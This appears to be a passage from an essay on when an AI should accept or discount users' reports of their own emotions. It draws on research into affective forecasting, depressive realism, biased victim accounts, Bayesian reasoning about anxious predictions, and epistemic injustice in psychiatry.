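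Kloosterboer draws on the philosopher Bennett Helm, who holds that caring about something consists largely of a pattern of emotions, desires, judgments and actions concerning it. Someone might sincerely say that punctuality matters to them but never worry about being late, set out early or apologise, in which case what they said would be false. People have some say in what they care about. This person could resolve to be punctual and gradually come to care about it, but the resolution alone wouldn't make them care.

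People have less authority about what matters to them than about whether their chest feels tight. After twenty years of marriage, a husband may know better than his wife does whether she cares about her career. But an AI that has read one message has seen almost none of the pattern in a user's life that shows what they care about, and the user has lived through all of it. The AI therefore has good reason to defer to users about what matters to them, even though they are sometimes wrong.

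### Concerns and forecasts

Suppose the anxious employee adds, "This job means everything to me. I would never recover from losing it." Both sentences are about what is at stake for her, but in the first she reports how much the job matters to her, and in the second she predicts how she would feel, and perhaps how she would manage, if she lost it.

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting, and much of the research comes from Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) includes a study of tenure decisions. Being denied tenure, a permanent post, is close to losing a job, because an assistant professor at an American university who is turned down usually has to leave. The researchers wrote to assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin who were awaiting a decision, and to former assistant professors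 who had received one in the previous ten years. The first group predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general at various times after each outcome. The second group rated their current happiness.

The 33 assistant professors who replied expected their happiness to average 3.42 over the first five years if the university turned them down and 5.90 if it promoted them. Among people who had received a decision within the past five years, those turned down actually averaged 4.71 and those promoted averaged 5.24. The paper also includes a larger study of students' breakups and a smaller one of voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas.

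| Event | Average forecast of happiness | Average happiness reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, up to two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Failure to get tenure, one to five years on | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Failure to get tenure, six to ten years on | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Election defeat, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The tenure result for the first five years is based on only seven people who were denied tenure. Candidates who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have minded it less. The breakup study compared 194 students who had never been through a breakup with 36 who recently had, some of whom may have ended the relationship themselves. The election study avoids these problems because the same voters predicted their feelings and later reported them, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 by telephone.

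The assistant professors' forecasts for six to ten years after the tenure decision were accurate. They expected the first years to be worse than they were, but on average they expected to recover eventually. The employee's forecast is gloomier than theirs.

Gilbert and colleagues list several reasons why people overestimate how long they will be unhappy. People picture the event alone and forget that other things will happen too. They also overlook their "psychological immune system", the ways they rationalise and reinterpret bad news until it bothers them less. On the day of the Texas election, voters who opposed George W. Bush rated his promise as a governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to think the same a month later if he won. By then their rating had risen to 3.60, although he hadn't yet taken office.

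The main criticism is that forecasters may not have been predicting what researchers later measured. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, pointed out that researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", then later ask how happy they are without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the event. To test this, Levine and colleagues followed 394 students through the 2008 presidential election. Supporters of John McCain predicted that they would be very unhappy if Barack Obama won (about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9). A few days after the result, those asked how they felt about Obama's election were about as unhappy as they had predicted, while those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted. Across supporters of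 both candidates, forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the election and at only 0.30 with later happiness in general.

In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the "in general" question said they had thought it was about the election. Two extra questions that made the meaning clearer also led another group of students to make milder forecasts about a disappointing exam grade.

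Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's team had also left out contrary evidence when pooling earlier studies and misclassified some of what they included. Part of the dispute was about how soon after an event to ask people how they feel. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, reported a new experiment in which people predicted how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. A short distraction can therefore produce much of the apparent error. Levine's team still accepts the part of the original finding that people overestimate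 how much an event will affect their general happiness.

"I would never recover" could mean that the employee would be miserable from then on, or that it would always hurt to think about the job. The research is evidence against the first reading but provides little evidence about the second, since McCain's supporters rated their feelings only days after the election. It also doesn't show that she would be fine, because people differ widely from the average, and an assistant professor who is denied tenure can often find another post, while the employee may lose her visa. If by "recover" she means paying the rent, whether she is right depends on her savings, which she knows, and on the local demand for her skills, which she may not know.

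None of this weakens her claim that the job means everything to her. She is describing what she cares about now, and she has years of her own reactions to judge that by. Her forecast of how she would feel after losing the job depends on how she will adapt and what else will happen, and people who have already lost such a job may have better evidence about both than she does. An AI can therefore accept how much she cares about the job without accepting her forecast. It can also treat the forecast as evidence of how much she cares, because people often say they would never get over losing something to express how much they love it. Losing a job she loves warrants fear even if she would be reasonably happy again in three years, but perhaps less fear than losing all prospect of happiness would.

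### Concerns that people discover after a loss

A man who has always called his job "just a way to pay the bills" is made redundant, and is surprised that he can't walk past the building without crying. Stichter and Fridland (2025), in *Emotional Self-Knowledge*, hold that emotions are appraisals of situations in relation to a person's goals, values and concerns, which the person isn't always aware of. On this view, the man can learn what he cared about by noticing what he feels. His present feeling is better evidence of his concern than anything he said about the job while he had it.

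His tears show that something mattered to him, but not what. He may miss the work, or his colleagues, or having somewhere to be at nine o'clock. He may also have come to value the job only once it was gone, in which case what he said earlier was true when he said it.

This reasoning also risks being circular. If the man's grief proves that he cared, and his caring makes the grief fitting, then on an agent-relative account any strong emotion would prove itself fitting. To avoid this, the evidence that someone cares has to include something besides the emotion being judged, and Helm's pattern can supply it. If the man used to stay late without being asked and talked about work over dinner, he probably cared about the job all along. An AI could ask him about those things, but it could do little with the grief alone.

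### People who have learned to want little

Some people don't care about something because they learned long ago that they wouldn't get it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster, who made the idea well known in the 1980s, illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose the woman's family had always given her sister anything worth having, and the woman wrote about the ring without anger: "It's fine, I never expected to get anything." If years of disappointment really have ended her wish for the ring, her report is true, and an AI that told her she secretly wanted it would be guessing. But it isn't clear how much we can conclude from her report. On an agent-relative account, she would have little reason for anger, so her family would have removed her grounds for resenting unfair treatment by continuing it long enough.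 On the object-value view, anger would still fit, because the woman getting used to her sister's conduct doesn't make it any better. The object-value view seems more believable, at least about anger.

But adapting is often sensible. A runner whose knees have given out may come to love gardening and stop minding about marathons, and there is no need to feel sorry for her. Asking each of the two women what she would want if she could have it may not reliably tell them apart, because the answer would be another forecast, and someone who has never expected anything may find it especially hard to give. An AI can accept that the woman doesn't mind about the ring and still mention that, depending on their mother's will, part of it may have belonged to her.

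### When a depressed person says that nothing matters

Suppose the depressed man whose friend hasn't replied now writes, "Nothing matters to me any more." This deserves as much authority as any other report of how someone feels, but it is a less reliable report of what he cares about, because people learn what they care about largely from what they feel, and a loss of interest or pleasure is one of the two main symptoms psychiatrists use to diagnose depression. He could be describing any of several conditions, and they have different consequences for fit.

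He may still care about his friend but be unable to feel it because of depression. What he has already written is some evidence that he does. He counted the days of silence and concluded that nobody cares about him, which would hardly trouble him if he no longer wanted anyone to care. If he does still care about his friend, his statement about himself is false. The silence still affects something he values, so hurt would be a fitting response if the friend really were neglecting him, and his numbness doesn't show that he has nothing to be hurt about.

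Depression may instead have removed the concern. If caring is a pattern of emotion, desire and action, and the whole pattern has gone, then he no longer cares and his report is correct. An agent-relative account would then have the uncomfortable result that the end of the friendship gives him no reason to grieve, and that the illness has made his indifference fitting. Pál-Wallin may be able to avoid this result, since he counts a person's commitments and identity as well as their current cares. A commitment to an old friend might survive some months of feeling nothing, though it is less clear that it would survive ten years. The object-value view avoids the problem, because the friendship may be worth grieving regardless of what he now feels about it.

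A third possibility is that his concerns have changed. He might now care above all about not being a burden, and so be relieved by his friend's silence. The relief would fit that concern, but not the concerns he had last year or those he may have after he recovers. Anyone using an agent-relative standard would have to decide which of these concerns count. If only the earlier ones do, they would have to treat every change of heart during an illness as a symptom, including changes the person would stand by later.

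If he recovers and cares about his friend again next spring, that won't show whether he cared throughout or stopped and started again. His behaviour while he is ill is better evidence, such as whether he brightens when the friend rings. He may also have stopped caring about his work but not about his daughter, so an AI would learn more by asking about particular people and things than by accepting or disputing the word "nothing". It should also ask whether he is thinking about suicide, since a statement like his can be a warning sign whether or not he has really stopped caring. If he adds that nothing will ever matter to him again, that is a prediction, and even people who aren't depressed often expect to stay unhappy for longer than they do.

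## When the emotion shapes the account of events

The depressed man knows better than anyone how numb he feels, but whether his friend is neglecting him is partly a fact about somebody else. An AI has to work that out from his message, and he wrote the message while he was depressed. This threatens to make the AI's judgment circular:

1. The AI judges from the user's account whether the emotion fits.
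2. The emotion has shaped the account.
3. An account that an emotion has shaped will present that emotion as fitting.
4. So if the AI finds that the emotion fits, its finding is weak evidence that the emotion really does fit.

A woman who is furious with her sister will probably describe the sister's behavior in a way that justifies her anger. An AI reading her description will then conclude that the anger is justified, and it might have concluded the same if the sister had done very little wrong. If so, the AI has learned nothing beyond the anger she had already stated.

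The AI's finding therefore isn't worth much, though the woman's anger may still be fitting and her account true. If her sister seems to have behaved reasonably even in the woman's own telling, however, that is fairly good evidence that fury doesn't fit, because any slant would have favoured the woman.

The AI has little besides the user's account to go on. It can draw on general knowledge, such as roughly how often friends take four days to answer a message, and some users paste in the invitation or the texts themselves. The woman's anger may affect which texts she pastes, but not what her sister wrote.

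People often present their emotions as fitting. *The interpretation of low mood and worry by high users* reports interviews with patients who made heavy use of specialist care for symptoms that doctors could not explain. The patients presented worry as a reasonable response to a threat and justified it with past events, such as a delayed diagnosis. One man had no symptoms of prostate cancer but worried about getting it because a friend had had it. Some admitted that they worried about their health more than most people but still thought their worry was appropriate.

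Other people argue against their own emotions. Someone who writes "I know this is silly, but I'm terrified of the flight" has described the situation as safe, so the AI has no reason to suspect her of exaggerating the danger. She may even be playing it down if her family has spent years telling her that she overreacts.

Experiments are needed to determine whether emotion has shaped an account, and the answer probably differs between parts of the account. A frightened person is unlikely to misreport whether a name is on an invitation, but fear can easily affect what they think a missing name means. One would therefore expect emotion to distort reports of events less than interpretations of them.

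### Anxiety

The employee's claim that her employer is going to fire her is a prediction, and researchers can test predictions by waiting to see whether they come true. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, LaFreniere and Newman (2020) tested the worries of 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry a great deal and find it hard to stop. For ten days the participants recorded their worries when prompted and reviewed them online each night. They tracked the outcomes over thirty days, and independent raters coded the records. Of the predictions, 91.4% did not come true, and the most common result for a single participant was that none did.

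That figure isn't the probability that the employee is wrong. Participants recorded passing worries of all kinds when prompted, whereas she has chosen to write about one worry for which she has some evidence. Thirty days was also too short to reveal a dismissal that an employer was planning for the spring. Because all 29 participants had the disorder, the study can't show whether calmer people's worries come true more often. The study tested predictions, so it provides no evidence that anxious people misreport past events.

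For each worry, participants gave one probability for how likely it felt and another for how likely they thought it was when they reasoned about it. In *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*, LaFreniere told Sloat that some people's gut feeling was 85% while their reasoned estimate was zero. An AI could ask the employee for both estimates. If she says she is terrified but puts the chance at one in twenty, her message didn't accurately reflect what she believes.

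Gagne, Agai and colleagues (2022), in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, studied how anxious people's beliefs become biased. About 65 Berkeley undergraduates wrote profiles for an imaginary technology internship, with their grades, test scores and a few lines on why they would make a good teammate. They then read pairs of other students' profiles and chose whom they would rather work with. Later, each student estimated the chance of being in the more popular half, then saw the results of twenty choices, ten in their favour and ten against, and revised the estimate after each one. Students with higher anxiety scores gave rejections more weight than successes, though their initial estimates were no lower than other students'.

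In the model that best matched the students' answers, each revision works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (b × result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a rejection. The learning rate η sets how far a student's estimate moves after each result, and averaged about 0.1. The bias b is below 1 for someone who gives good news too little weight. Suppose a student starts at 50%. If b is 1, a success raises the estimate to 55% and a rejection lowers it to 45%. If b is 0.6, a rejection still lowers it to 45%, but a success raises it only to 51%. With equal numbers of successes and rejections, this student's estimate will drift down towards 30%.

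The employee may be doing something similar if she gives full weight to the missing name and hardly any to Monday's praise. She could then report both events correctly and still greatly overestimate the danger to her job. The evidence for this pattern is modest. Anxiety and the bias correlated at −0.32, and a simpler analysis without the model showed only a trend. The participants were also students with a range of anxiety scores, competing for an internship that didn't exist.

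### Depression

Some psychologists have argued that depression makes people's judgments more accurate, in which case a depressed person's account would deserve extra trust. This idea, called depressive realism, comes from a 1979 study of college students by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* describes the study as foundational. Students chose whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a green light. When they had none, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some, while depressed students were more accurate.

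*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* discusses the possibility that depressed people judge their control over a light more accurately because they press the button less. If so, their accuracy may have little to do with insight. Suppose the light comes on three times in four whatever anyone does. Someone who presses nearly every time sees the light follow most presses and rarely has a chance to see it come on without one. Someone who presses half the time soon notices that pressing makes no difference. Doing less would help a depressed person judge the button, but it would not help him judge why a friend hasn't replied.

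The difference is small in any case. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an advantage in realism of 0.07 standard deviations for depressed people. Both groups were too positive on average, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and others by 0.29. The advantage was only 0.03 in studies that had an objective standard for checking the judgments, compared with 0.15 in studies that had none.

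Amelia Shepley Dev and colleagues tried to repeat the 1979 result with 246 online workers and 134 students, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that the online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, while symptoms predicted no particular bias among the students. It adds that it is debatable whether this was a direct replication. But an earlier study of psychiatric patients, *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), also counts against the idea that depressed people are generally realistic, because patients with major depression underestimated their control when they had some.

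*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review so far, combined 151 samples with 33,043 participants and found that depressed people were less accurate by 0.09 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen person without depression only about 52 or 53 times in 100. An AI that knows only that a user is depressed therefore has almost no reason to trust his judgment less.

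The average combines tasks with different results. Depressed people were more likely to do better when judging how much control they had, or when the task was complex and about themselves. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound* reports, for example, that they were better than healthy participants at telling from video clips who was lying. They were more likely to do worse with ambiguous social information or when judging other people's emotions, especially if their depression was severe. Four days without a reply is very ambiguous social information, so an AI should give the depressed man's interpretation somewhat less weight, at least if he is severely depressed.

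Predictions show a clearer bias. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues of 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the chance that each of forty ordinary events, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, would happen to them in the coming month. One and two months later, they reported which events had happened. Participants with high levels of symptoms underestimated the likelihood of good events, while those with low levels overestimated it. For bad events, the high-symptom group's predictions were less accurate but not consistently too pessimistic.

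Gagne and colleagues found similar pessimism about the present. Students with more depressive symptoms started with lower estimates of their own popularity, before they received any feedback. Their profiles were not significantly less popular, and differences in popularity didn't explain their lower estimates. If the depressed man is like these students, he may already have believed that people didn't care about him before his friend stopped replying.

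Studies of couples come closer to his situation. Overall and Hammond (2013), in *Biased and accurate*, asked both members of 78 couples to report every day for three weeks on their partner's commitment and behaviour, and compared each person's reports with the partner's own. People with more depressive symptoms underestimated their partner's commitment and overestimated how badly the partner behaved. But they were also better at noticing day-to-day changes in both, much as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy can still show correctly that someone has gained a kilo.

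This result suggests that "nobody cares about me" deserves less credit than "she has been colder to me since Thursday", even when the same depressed person says both. An AI could ask the man whether four days is unusual for this friend. It shouldn't rely on the result too heavily, though, because the partners were judging their own commitment and behaviour, and if they flattered themselves, some of the apparent bias was accurate. *Depression and Empathic Accuracy in Couples* also reports contrary evidence from laboratory tests of 51 couples. Women with more depressive symptoms were worse at inferring what their partners were thinking and feeling, though the tests showed no such link for men. Depressed people may notice a change in someone's behaviour without being any better at working out the reason for it.

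Overall and Hammond's study also suggests that reports of events can be distorted. Participants' reports of how their partner behaved that day were too negative, even though such reports are closer to event reports than "nobody cares about me" is. Participants probably had to interpret some of the behaviour, since one person might call a partner "cold" where another would say "tired". Reporting that someone didn't reply takes much less interpretation.

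### Grievance

A person who feels wronged has a motive to tell the story in a particular way, whether or not they have a disorder. Baumeister and colleagues (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to describe a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. As victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible and the harm as continuing. As perpetrators, they gave reasons for what they had done and treated it as an isolated incident that was now over.

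The accounts described different incidents, so the study can't show that either side distorted anything. People may remember being angry mainly when someone has treated them badly for no reason. Another possibility, suggested by Baumeister and colleagues, is that a victim puts up with several provocations in silence before reacting, while the perpetrator sees only the last one and thinks the reaction excessive. If the sister has been taking their mother's things for years, the woman's anger about the ring may look out of proportion only to someone who doesn't know about the other things.

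Researchers need to know the facts of an incident to tell who is distorting it. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) gave participants a story, asked them to identify with either the victim or the perpetrator, and had them retell it in their own words. In all three of their studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story about equally, and both distorted it more than participants who took neither role. They did this mostly by leaving out facts that didn't suit them. Victims also dwelt on details that made the offence seem severe and played down the perpetrator's kind acts, while perpetrators embellished the mitigating circumstances.

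Participants who had only read about the incident still slanted it, so the woman, whose own mother's ring is at stake, could easily do the same without lying. Her sister did sell the ring without telling her. But the woman may have left out that her sister paid for the funeral, or that the two of them had agreed to sell most of the jewellery. Her account would then mislead the AI even if everything in it were true.

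Research on children supports this distinction between the events and the rest of the story. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected two stories from each of 112 children and teenagers, one about being hurt by a peer and one about hurting a peer. The stories were equally long and detailed and described similar harmful acts, but they differed in coherence and in what else the children included.

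Retelling a story may make it more slanted. In four experiments reported in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000), participants read a story, wrote a biased letter about one of its characters and later tried to remember the original. The letters contained more of the details that suited their purpose, and their slant affected what participants later remembered. By the time the woman writes to an AI, she may have told three friends about the ring. Asking her to explain why she is so angry could prompt another slanted retelling, particularly if the AI tends to agree with whoever is telling the story.

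An AI could learn a good deal by asking the woman what her sister would say happened. The sister's account would probably be just as slanted, so the truth needn't lie halfway between the two accounts. But each would probably include facts the other left out. The woman may know some of what her sister would say, and if she reports a fact that counts against her own anger, the AI has good reason to believe it.

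### Bleak accounts that are true

Depressed people's lives often go worse than other people's. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Constance Hammen followed women for a year. Raters judged how threatening each event was without knowing how the woman had reacted to it. Women with recurrent depression had more stressful events that they had helped cause, especially conflicts with other people, than women without depression. Hammen called this stress generation. The depressed man may have left three of his friend's messages unanswered last month, and the friend may have given up on him as a result. The coldness he reports would then be real, even though he helped cause it.

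Researchers call life events dependent if they may result from a person's own behaviour or state of mind, and call events such as natural disasters independent. Zavos, Dalton and colleagues (2019) asked almost 4,000 people in Sri Lanka whether 19 independent and 22 dependent events had ever happened to them (*The relationship between independent and dependent life events and depression symptoms*). Both kinds of event were associated with more depressive symptoms, and people in financial hardship reported more events of both kinds.

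Independent events are those that depression can't cause, such as a flood. A link between these events and depression suggests that misfortune makes people depressed, so part of what sounds like a symptom in a person's account may be a cause of the depression. But the survey relied on people's memories, and depressed people may recall more of what has gone wrong. People are unlikely to misremember the death of a child, but the list of independent events also included being "scolded or criticised unfairly" by a superior, and a depressed person might well think criticism unfair when a witness would not.

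According to *A multimethod investigation of depressive symptoms, perceived understanding, and relationship quality*, people with more depressive symptoms felt less understood by their partners. When researchers observed couples discussing a conflict, the partners of more depressed people really were less accurate about what those people thought and felt, but didn't realise it. If an AI had asked these partners whether they understood, they would have sincerely said yes, even though the complaint against them was at least partly true.

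In *Depressed mood and perception of negative partner behavior in couple interactions* (2024), Luginbuehl, Schoebi and colleagues had 72 couples report on their interactions several times a day for two weeks. When people felt more depressed, they thought their partners were more distant and hurtful. But at those times their partners also found them more distant and felt worse treated. Two people who both feel rejected may well be treating each other badly. The researchers couldn't establish whether the mood or the perceptions came first.

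Distorted beliefs can also become true because of how people act on them. Nickola Overall's research group at the University of Auckland reports that people who distrust their partner's intentions overestimate how negative the partner's emotions are, and behave with more hostility as a result. The partner may eventually become as negative as they feared. The employee's fear could work in the same way if three nights without sleep lead her to make mistakes that her manager notices.

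Distortion and real adversity can occur together. In Maffly-Kipp's study, participants with high levels of depressive symptoms predicted too few good events, but they also had fewer good events than the other participants. If a depressed user expects little from the coming month, it will probably go better than they expect but still be worse than most people's.

### How much to discount

Bayes' theorem combines the risk of distortion with the chance that things really are bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 employees are in a position like hers and 10 of them are in real danger of dismissal. The probability of danger before anyone reports anything, called the prior, is then 10%. Of the 10 in danger, 90% say so, which makes 9 true reports. Of the 90 who are safe, 30% also say they are in danger, which makes 27 false alarms. Of these 36 reports, 9 are true, so when an AI hears one,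 the probability of danger rises from 10% to 25%.

Anxious people presumably raise more false alarms. If 70% of the safe employees report danger, there are 63 false alarms and 9 true reports, so the probability that a report is true is 9 in 72, or 12.5%. But anxious people may also be in danger more often, because trouble at work makes people anxious and can also result from anxiety. With a prior of 20%, there are 18 true reports and 56 false alarms, and the probability is about 24%.

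| Employee | Prior chance of danger | Reports danger when it is real | Reports danger when safe | Chance of danger after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Many false alarms | 10% | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Many false alarms, higher prior | 20% | 90% | 70% | About 24% |

Even with many false alarms, the employee's report raises the probability from 10% to 12.5%. Any false alarm rate below 90% would raise it, because people would still report danger more often when it was real. At 90%, the probability would stay at 10%. Her report would be evidence of safety only if she were more likely to report danger when safe than when in danger, and nothing in the research on anxiety suggests that. So distortion is a reason to give her account less weight, but not to ignore it.

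An AI that discounted her account because of her anxiety, but ignored that she might be in more danger than most, would arrive at 12.5% when the right answer was about 24%. The right answer is almost the same as the figure for the employee with few false alarms because, in this example, the higher prior almost cancels the distortion.

Nobody knows these numbers for real users. LaFreniere and Newman's 91.4% is the share of worries that turned out to be false, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe situations in which people worry. If people worry about 90% of the things that do go wrong, about 8.6% of worries would come true with a prior of 3% and a false alarm rate of 30%. Almost the same share would come true with a prior of 7% and a false alarm rate of 70%. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, so an AI can't use it to work out how much to discount an anxious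 person's prediction. The right discount is even harder to estimate for the woman with the ring, because nobody has counted how often people who are furious with a sister have good reason to be.

It would also be wrong to apply a single false alarm rate to a whole message. The employee might raise many false alarms about dismissal but almost never report that her name was missing from an invitation when it was there. Suppose that names go missing three times as often for people whose employers are about to dismiss them. Her report of the missing name alone would raise the probability of dismissal from 10% to 25%, whether she was anxious or calm. If the missing name is what terrified her, the AI shouldn't raise the probability again because of her terror, since that would count the same evidence twice.

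The exact discount often affects the advice less than one might expect. If losing the job would also mean losing her visa, a one-in-eight chance is enough to justify some fear and to make it worth asking her manager about the meeting, though it may not justify terror. An AI that can't tell whether the chance is one in eight or one in four can say that the missing name is weak evidence and suggest how she might find out more, but it has no grounds for telling her that her job is safe.

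## What goes wrong when a listener overrides a report

If an AI wrongly tells the employee that her job is safe, she may believe it and end up mistaken about something she had understood correctly. She may then stop looking for another job. Some philosophers would add that a listener who trusts her account less than it deserves can wrong her even if nothing bad comes of it.

### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

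The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. Testimonial injustice, one of two kinds she distinguished in a 2007 book, happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, retell her example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says that it is, but racial prejudice stops the officer from believing him. Doubting a known liar is not an injustice, because the listener has a good reason for the doubt.

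Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to understand it, because their society lacks the concept they need. The concept is missing because people like them have had little part in shaping the society's shared ideas. Fricker's example is sexual harassment. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) explain in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* that before it had a name, other people found it hard to believe what women said about certain kinds of abuse at work.

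Deferring to a report can't correct hermeneutical injustice. A secretary in 1960 might have sincerely said that she was "too sensitive" about her manager's behaviour, and a listener who accepted this would not have helped her understand what was happening. She needed someone to suggest another description. A listener who overrides a report also supplies another description, but expects the speaker to accept it.

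### Patients whom doctors did not believe

Crichton and colleagues argue that people with mental disorders are especially likely to suffer testimonial injustice. Doctors learn to value test results above what patients tell them, and many people regard psychiatric patients as generally irrational. A listener may conclude from one delusion that nothing the patient says is credible.

In one of their cases, a young man had spent about an hour close to a cliff edge when worried passers-by rang the police. He agreed to enter hospital and stay voluntarily, but the staff did not trust him to stay and had him detained. At a tribunal, his community psychiatric nurse said he had had suicidal thoughts for years, had often gone to the same cliff and had several times been a voluntary patient. The hospital's own notes recorded all of this. She accepted that there would always be some risk, but thought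 he and the people around him could manage it without detention. The tribunal ended the detention.

Crichton and colleagues conclude from such cases that doctors should accept what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to. They grant that people have unconscious desires and can be wrong about themselves, but point out that nobody else has access to many of the things a patient can report. This rule is close to first-person authority. It covers the young man's statement that he wanted to stay in hospital, but not a prediction about whether he would still want to stay at three in the morning. The best evidence on that was his record as a voluntary patient.

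The rule doesn't cover another of their cases. When Crichton was a medical student in Munich, a young man on a psychiatric ward said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this for a delusion of grandeur, and so for evidence of psychosis, but it later turned out to be true. A presumption in favour of what the young man said about his own desires and beliefs wouldn't have helped him, because this claim was about his family.

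A weaker duty would have helped both men. According to *Spiritually significant hallucinations*, Anna Drożdżowicz holds that clinicians have a duty to ask patients about their experiences and attend to what they say. A listener can do that without first deciding what to believe.

Patients also change what they say when they expect disbelief. Crichton and colleagues write that people who know psychiatric services well may hide psychotic symptoms because admitting to them can lead to detention. If they admit to them anyway, a psychiatrist may infer that they are too ill to keep hiding them. Speakers may also leave out what they expect a listener to misunderstand, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. *Epistemic injustice in the therapeutic relationship in psychiatry* (Sakakibara, 2023) gives the example of a depressed gay man whose friend has outed him. He may not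 mention it to a psychiatrist who seems to know nothing about such problems. If an AI takes a user less seriously once she mentions her anxiety disorder, she has a reason not to mention it next time, and the AI will then know less about her.

### Prejudice or sound evidence

The previous section gave evidence that anxiety, depression and grievance can distort people's accounts, so a listener who discounts those accounts may be using evidence well. Kious and colleagues develop this into the best case against applying Fricker's idea to psychiatry. A patient's race or gender has no bearing on whether she knows she is in pain, so a doctor who doubts her on those grounds is prejudiced. But a psychiatric diagnosis often does bear on how reliable someone is, so telling doctors to ignore it would mean telling them to ignore evidence.

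They imagine being called to see a depressed and suicidal patient in an emergency room. He denies having recently tried to kill himself, but a blood test and marks on his neck suggest otherwise. He could die if they take him at his word. They fear that doctors anxious not to appear unjust would feel obliged to act as though they believed everything patients told them.

Kious and colleagues also deny that psychiatrists generally distrust patients, since psychiatrists get most of their information from them. They say a psychiatrist would at first doubt a patient who claimed to be Elon Musk's adult son, but would then ring his relatives, read his records and keep talking to him. In their view, the staff in the cliff case failed by ordinary clinical standards by not reading the notes, and the idea of epistemic injustice adds nothing to that criticism.

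Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, could find no study measuring how common epistemic injustice is in medicine. The literature relies on individual cases, many of which may not meet Fricker's definition, which requires prejudice in the listener. The consultant in Munich may have had none. Very few people on any ward are related to a head of government, so he may have made a reasonable judgment that happened to be wrong. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that the groups Fricker wrote about are no less able to know or report things than anyone else, whereas some patients are, for example during psychosis or delirium.

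Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023) reply to Kious, Lewis and Kim in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, writing that they know of nobody who wants doctors to believe everything patients say. The aim, they say, is to keep doctors from reducing a person to a diagnosis, at which point "all testimonies become a symptom". They add that patients still report being treated this way despite clinical standards meant to prevent it.

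The critics are right that nobody knows how common the injustice is. Kidd and colleagues point to a large literature of patients' bad experiences, but a patient who feels disbelieved usually can't tell whether the doctor was prejudiced or had a good reason. Still, we can judge whether it was reasonable to doubt a particular report without knowing how often doctors get it wrong. The research on depression gives almost no reason to trust depressed people less in general, but it does support adjusting their forecasts of good events upwards. A listener therefore has grounds to doubt a depressed man's forecast that next month will bring nothing good. Doubting his statement that his friend hasn't replied goes beyond the evidence, even if the listener bears him no ill will.

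Evidence about a group is different from evidence about a particular speaker. Sakakibara, a psychiatrist in Tokyo, thinks a listener may treat what a patient says as a symptom only if the listener has sound evidence beyond the diagnosis itself, does it for the patient's benefit, and does it no more than necessary.

Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, went to an emergency room with an unusual and severe headache. The doctor learned of her diagnosis and sent her home without a proper examination, but she had bleeding around the brain. The doctor's only evidence for discounting her report was about people with schizophrenia in general, and it was poor evidence even about them, since schizophrenia doesn't make a haemorrhage less likely.

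The other patient, Mr M.G., had threatened to attack someone he accused of abusing a close relative. A psychiatrist took the accusation for a delusion and had him detained, but it later turned out to be true. Mr M.G. was also irritable, though, his speech was pressured, and he thought the television was referring to him and had other fears of persecution. Sakakibara therefore calls this a case of epistemic bad luck, Fricker's term for when a listener makes a reasonable judgment that happens to be wrong. Fricker's own example is a truthful speaker who looks shifty and keeps pausing because they are very shy.

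The psychiatrist did have evidence about Mr M.G. himself. But the threat and the other symptoms were reason enough to act without concluding that the accusation was false. If someone had left that question open, they might have checked on the relative sooner. When a frightened user also seems dangerous, an AI can likewise respond to the risk of violence without deciding whether the user's account is true.

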